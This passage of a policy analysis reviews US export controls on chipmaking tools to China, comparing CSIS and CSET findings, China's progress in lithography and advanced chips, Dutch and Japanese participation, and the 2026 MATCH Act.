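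Chinese suppliers won 47 percent of equipment tenders from Chinese foundries between January and August 2023. Japan's exports of chipmaking tools to China rose 82 percent in a year, to $3.32 billion in the first quarter of 2024. The authors also cite a New York Federal Reserve study, which found that affected American suppliers lost 8.6 percent of their revenue after export controls, while non-American firms selling to the targeted Chinese companies gained. The finding is compatible with Allen's figures, because a toolmaker can sell more each year and still sell less than it would have without controls.

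The two CSIS papers disagree widely about how much of its chipmaking equipment China makes itself. Reinsch and colleagues report that the Chinese-made share of tools rose from 21 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2023. Allen calculates that Chinese firms supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, and cites another estimate of 15 percent. Allen's figure measures spending, so if the 40 percent figure counts machines, the low price of Chinese tools would explain some of the difference. Neither paper reconciles the two figures.

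Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the work of Reinsch and colleagues. Much of its evidence that other foreign firms are replacing American ones comes from interviews with American toolmakers, which would benefit from looser controls. Reinsch and colleagues acknowledge that public data on the trend are scarce. Allen's paper received funding from the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

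Both sides accept that the controls strengthened China's motivation. Another CSIS piece, *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, concludes that the controls left China's policy unchanged but "no doubt accelerated" its efforts. The two sides still disagree about how much the added effort has produced better tools.

### Which tools China has learned to make

In July 2025, CSET published a study of world market shares that helps here. The table shows selected tools.

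| Type of tool | China's gain, 2019–2024 (percentage points) | Leading supplier in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing simple chips (linear and discrete) | 24 | China, 69% |
| Dry stripping, which removes photoresist | 17 | China and Japan, 35% each |
| Dry etching | 9 | United States, 59% |
| Physical vapour deposition | 9 | United States, 86% |
| Polishing | 8 | United States, 60% |
| Chemical vapour deposition | 6 | United States, 78% |
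| Lithography | Negligible | Netherlands, 79% |

China gained most where the technology is relatively simple. In atomic layer deposition, which builds up films one layer of atoms at a time and matters for the most advanced chips, China still had less than 1 percent of the market. Its position in dry stripping comes in large part from Mattson Technology, an American firm that a Chinese state-backed investor bought in 2016.

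The timing gives some support to Reinsch and colleagues. China's jump in polishing tools came just after the October 2022 rules, and the Chinese firm Piotech gained nearly all its share of the chemical vapour deposition market in the last two years of the period. But Chinese fabs were also buying far more equipment, which would have raised their domestic suppliers' share of the world market even if those suppliers had taken no market share from foreign competitors within China.

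CSET's data give less support to the idea that other foreign firms are replacing American ones. Across all deposition tools, the American share held roughly steady, while Japan's fell about as much as China's rose. But the data do not show where each tool was sold, so American firms could be losing market share to Japanese ones inside China. The data also exclude tools that a company such as Huawei makes for its own use.

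CSET thinks the controls accelerated China's push to make its own tools. That seems right for polishing, etching and deposition, but any such effect is hard to see in the lithography figures up to 2024. Design software looks more like lithography, since CSIS's companion paper on EDA finds that American firms remain dominant, though their share is slowly declining.

### Advanced chips without EUV

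Chinese fabs have nevertheless made more advanced chips than the controls were supposed to allow. SMIC made and sold 7 nm chips in 2022, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Allen's 2022 essay had listed 14 nm as SMIC's most advanced process in mass production. The controls had not shut down SMIC's advanced production lines, and in 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with a 7 nm SMIC chip.

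SMIC made 7 nm chips with immersion DUV scanners, many of which it could buy legally. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and on about a dozen of the most critical layers an older scanner has to make two to four exposures. AEI estimates that a Chinese fab uses one and a half to two times as many hours of scanner time per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. The disadvantage grows at smaller nodes. SMIC's 5 nm process reportedly costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, and as few as 20 percent of the chips may work.

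China has enough scanners to pay this penalty. AEI estimates that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024. A scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour without ever stopping makes 2.4 million passes a year. If each wafer needs about 100 passes, then

90 × 2.4 million / 100 ≈ 2.2 million wafers a year.

Real fabs would produce less, because machines stop for maintenance and some will make older chips. But a wafer holds dozens of AI chips, so even a small part of this capacity would cover Huawei's needs. Memory, packaging and defective chips are likely to limit Huawei's output more than the number of scanners.

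Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, but AEI says that most of them used stockpiled silicon made by TSMC. The target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into the finished chips, and more of these will have to come from Chinese fabs as the stockpile runs out. AEI expects China to have the capacity, but a forecast is weaker evidence than actual production. It also puts China's current capacity at only 1 to 2 percent of the American-led industry's. CSET's prediction of continued dependence has therefore held up better for the number of chips China can make than for the process node.

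### China's progress in lithography

CSET forecast in 2021 that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV tools. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has confirmed that China is developing EUV tools, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that a Chinese EUV prototype exists but had produced no chips by August 2026.

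In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source that it said had 90 percent Chinese components. Its output was 15 watts, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that mass production is three to five years away. This one component would therefore be ready in 2029 at the earliest, and it would still have to be combined with mirrors and other precision parts. Experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can build a viable machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. CSET's forecast looks sound so far, though it covers about five more years.

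China is further along with immersion DUV. It began producing its own machines by July 2026, as Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. Production started later than the 2015 roadmap intended, and the planned output is five machines a year, compared with about 130 from ASML. The leading Chinese machine relies on lenses from Zeiss, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. Zeiss sells these lenses only to ASML. So the component controls that CSET and Allen favoured target a real weakness, but somebody has already got around them.

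### Allen's position in 2025, and US policy since

Allen told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the controls on chipmaking tools were the most important controls. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) points out that SMIC had been at 7 nm for years, and argues that with EUV machines Chinese chipmakers might have caught up with the world's best. He gives Huawei as an example of what the controls prevented. In 2019 Huawei launched a 7 nm AI chip made by TSMC, a year before Nvidia had one, but it could not meet demand after the United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020.

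Allen was more measured than in 2022 about how the controls affected Chinese self-reliance. He said they had "both helped and hindered" Chinese firms and had been implemented in a flawed way. But he thought no change in American policy would persuade China to give up the goal of self-reliance, so the United States should make achieving it as expensive and complicated as possible.

US policy on chips then moved away from the ban he had defended. Under a rule published in January 2026, officials consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case if the seller meets extra security requirements. By May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 such chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the number requested, according to congressional figures in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approved total is more than Huawei's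 reported shipments for all of 2025. The head of BIS had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's sources in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approvals bring back the problem that Allen thought only a ban on every buyer could solve.

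*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them, even though the US had approved the sales. That same week in November, the government blocked Chinese companies from using the newest chips remotely. It was also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, had diverted chips to China, as Allen had feared data centres abroad might do. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of the older chips needed no further restrictions.

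## Why the Netherlands and Japan were needed, and how far they joined

Export controls on chipmaking tools only work if Chinese fabs cannot buy the same machines elsewhere. American firms make neither EUV nor immersion DUV scanners, so the Netherlands and Japan decide whether Chinese fabs can buy the tools that CSET considered most important.

An export control is unilateral when one country imposes it alone, and plurilateral when the few countries that make an item restrict it together. The established route, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is slower and involves more countries. Its 42 members agree by consensus on lists of military goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

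In *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*, a summary, CSET warns that if the United States restricts exports without its allies, China may buy from non-American firms instead, which would hurt American industry and have little effect on China.

Khan expected joint controls to be slow and difficult to agree through Wassenaar, and in 2022 CSET called Wassenaar "too large and unwieldy" for the purpose. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) explains why. Members can usually add items only once a year, and adding one can take up to three years even without strong objections. Russia is a member and can block any proposal. The founding document also rules out controls directed at a particular state, so Wassenaar could not adopt a control on China alone even if every member wanted one.

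Khan proposed a new forum of the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. Its members would agree on which items to control, how strictly to license them and which foreign organisations to restrict, and each would then change its own laws. If a firm moved production to a country outside the forum, the firm's home government could extend the controls to the new factory. A separate forum could also include Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips but is not an official member of Wassenaar.

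### How Khan meant to win the allies over

Joining the controls would cost the allies money. According to Khan, ASML earned 15 percent of its revenue in China, Tokyo Electron 18 percent and Nikon 28 percent.

As a first inducement, Khan proposed that the United States restrict its own tools at the same time, which would give it "skin in the game". He noted that American toolmakers would lose many of these sales anyway once the allies acted, because a Chinese fab without scanners has no use for the rest of a production line. The American restrictions would therefore lose few additional sales if the allies followed but many if they didn't, which is a reason for the allies to take the offer seriously.

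Khan also proposed that an American agency fund research at the affected firms in every participating country, to make up for their lost margins. The agency could license the results to all of them. He said the money was partly meant to persuade allied governments. Congress would probably find it harder to approve aid for Dutch and Japanese companies than for American ones, a problem he did not discuss.

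If the Dutch still refused, Khan's fallback was to rely on Japan, which he thought was more inclined to cooperate. He suggested an earlier US-Japan agreement on supercomputer exports as a template.

Khan argued that, given the burden on allies, the United States should use the foreign direct product rule only against major security risks when cooperation had failed. The rule had worked against Huawei because TSMC obeyed it. He added that the United States could use it as a bargaining tool to get other countries to agree to joint controls on chips.

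*Preserving the Chokepoints*, a 2022 CSET brief, warned again of the dangers of acting alone. An ordinary unilateral control usually does not stop an American toolmaker from supplying China from a foreign factory, so it gives the firm a reason to move production abroad. The foreign direct product rule blocks those sales for a while, but in the long run it encourages companies to stop using American technology so that the rule no longer applies to them.

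The brief's evidence that controls were already driving production abroad is weak. Applied Materials said that half its manufacturing was in Singapore, and KLA and Lam Research had invested heavily in foreign plants. But CSET found that many of the reasons for producing abroad predated the controls. The firms had bought foreign companies, wanted to be near chipmakers in East Asia, and needed engineers. Allen's later figures support the warning better because they show American toolmakers increasingly supplying China from outside the United States.

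### How the idea reached policy

The first important Dutch restriction came before CSET had published its proposals. In 2019 the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China, and Khan's first brief on chipmaking tools appeared only that December. Allen and Goldston credit the first Trump administration, which reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about what China might do with the technology. Dutch records support this account. In an internal October 2020 memo, the Ministry of Defence referred to an "emphatic appeal" from the United States. The ministry also concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons.

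CSET had clearer routes into American policy after that. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan move towards a presumption of denial for exports of EUV and immersion DUV tools to China. Khan had proposed the same policy two months earlier. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, sat on the commission and then took a senior post in the Biden White House. Tarun Chhabra, a CSET fellow, joined the National Security Council, and Khan later worked there and at the Commerce Department.

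People who had helped develop these ideas could therefore act on them. It is harder to show that the papers changed anyone's mind. The American chip industry's trade association had also proposed a new forum in 2020, and the State Department already had a project on coordinating controls on sensitive technology. The government ignored parts of CSET's advice in October 2022, when it acted before its allies and banned chip sales to civilian buyers. CSET probably gave a detailed plan and some staff to a government that was already moving in this direction.

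### What the allies agreed to in 2023

American officials knew the October 2022 controls could not stay unilateral. One told Reuters they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", and Allen urged the government to win its allies' support. In early 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly reached a deal, though they did not publish its terms. The two allies announced new rules that March. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool in July. In September the Dutch began enforcing their rule, which covered advanced tools including some immersion DUV machines.

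Allen and Goldston call the deal a "legitimate breakthrough", but they agree with Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, that it left large gaps. Wolf told a Senate committee in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help China's advanced fabs, which Americans now needed a licence to do. Neither country would restrict named Chinese companies as the US entity list does, or adopt an equivalent of the American controls on supplies to Chinese toolmakers.

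The allies were also less strict about licences. The United States generally applied a presumption of denial, but Reuters reported that Japan would not. The Dutch trade minister described her country's policy as "country-neutral", with officials judging each application on its merits. Khan had warned against this case-by-case approach.

Chinese fabs had months to stockpile between the announcements and enforcement. According to a Financial Times analysis of customs data, China's imports of chipmaking tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of these imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

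Both countries later went further. The Dutch extended their controls to less advanced DUV machines in September 2024, and in January 2025 announced controls on more measuring and testing equipment. Japan announced that month that it would add 21 items to its list. Germany put some inspection and etching tools on its national list in July 2024, although that spring it had been reluctant to stop shipments of Zeiss optical components to China when American officials asked. Even so, about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking tools in the first three quarters of 2024 went to China.

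### Which legal powers the allies lack

Allen and Goldston compared export laws to find out whether the allies could have done more. The table gives their findings for the Netherlands and Japan, the two countries that matter most for lithography.

| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control items that are not on international lists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict named companies | Yes, for broad security reasons | Only through sanctions | Only for links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
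| Control unlisted items because a buyer will use them to make advanced chips | Yes | No | No |
| Stop citizens from servicing advanced fabs | Yes | Only for certain weapons-related and military uses | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Control goods made abroad with the country's technology | Yes | No | No |

After Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved some of the production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis. The move was legal and defeated much of the purpose of the restrictions.

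The gap on servicing may be narrower in practice than it looks in the table. The Dutch government reportedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service and supply spare parts for its machines in China. A country that controls spare parts can prevent some repairs even if it has no power over the engineers.

Allen and Goldston conclude that the allies have most or all of the legal powers they need, and that a lack of will and enforcement staff is the bigger obstacle. Their best evidence is that the Netherlands and Japan both used powers they already had in 2023. The Dutch relied on an EU provision that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Japan used a law from 1949. The EU cannot make its members adopt such controls.

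Governments can also read their laws more broadly. The United States stopped Americans from helping advanced Chinese fabs by deciding that such help could support weapons of mass destruction. European countries have similar powers over weapons-related services but do not interpret them this way. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing powers to impose restrictions they had previously thought would need new laws.

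The allies have reasons to hesitate. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that his country "won't just swallow" Dutch cooperation with the American controls. Former US officials said allied governments did not really understand why Washington wanted China-specific controls, or see a shared security reason for them. Allen and Goldston recommend that the allies restrict their citizens' work for advanced Chinese fabs, adopt controls that apply to all of China, and write their own versions of the foreign direct product rule. All of these changes depend on first persuading the allied governments.

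### The MATCH Act

As of spring 2026, the United States had not substantively updated its own controls on chips and chipmaking tools since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act to force Washington and its allies to act.

The bill would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China. It would also deny foreign tools, servicing and technical support to all facilities run by five Chinese chipmakers (CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC), according to Senator Ricketts's office (2026). An early version included a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve chips at very low temperatures, but an amendment removed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. A committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives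 (2026) uses CSET's vocabulary, giving agencies 90 days to identify "key chokepoint" tools and the Chinese facilities that warrant controls. Agencies would have to repeat the review annually for five years.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a draft from March, would give American agencies 150 days to extend controls to all American-made tools of the covered kinds, and allies the same 150 days to align their own controls. The deadline appears under the heading "exhaustion of diplomatic recourse". If allies failed to show enough progress, the Commerce Department would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their tools. CNAS (2026) notes that a national security waiver could allow more time for negotiation.

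Since December 2024, one version of the rule has covered foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American chip, and a chip counts as American if American machines helped to make it. Allen and Goldston take this to mean effectively every chip on earth. The US government applied the rule to South Korean chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory because it judged that South Korea lacked equivalent controls. The Commerce Department could therefore already use the rule against an ally, and the MATCH Act would largely take away its choice over whether to do so.

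Supporters have tried to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill. A member of the U.S. House of Representatives filed a version as an amendment in June 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reposted by Senator Banks's office, cited several sources who expected the Act to go into the Senate's defence bill. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October. The Act had still not become law in mid-November.

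The Dutch government objects to the bill's reach beyond American borders. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, only that June, but the pact has evidently not settled who decides what ASML may export.

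ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. ASML also has sales at risk, which IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts at up to $9 billion. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, about twice the share in Khan's figures, so Dutch cooperation has become more expensive since he proposed paying for it.

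The Act shares CSET's main goal. In 2020, Khan and Flynn wanted the same three countries to withhold immersion DUV tools, and Khan later wanted to stop foreign firms from repairing machines that China already had. Controlling American tools too is consistent with his advice about "skin in the game". He also saw the foreign direct product rule as bargaining leverage, although he was thinking of joint controls on chips.

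The Act departs from CSET's advice by making the rule the standard penalty for missing a deadline. Khan wanted to reserve it for rare cases and to compensate allied firms for their losses. He was also open to exempting allied companies' fabs in China, whereas Tom's Hardware describes the lithography ban as applying to every buyer in the country. *Preserving the Chokepoints* advised against all unilateral controls on tools and warned that even far-reaching ones would lead companies to design products without American technology. That warning is less convincing under the December 2024 version of the rule, because to avoid the rule a toolmaker would have to find chips made without any American machines.

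CNAS makes a good argument for the threat. Even allies that share Washington's concerns do not want to be the first to give up the Chinese market, and a common deadline would let them all move together. A deadline would help with a government that wants the controls but is waiting for others to act. It would do less to persuade the Dutch, who object to Washington deciding for them.
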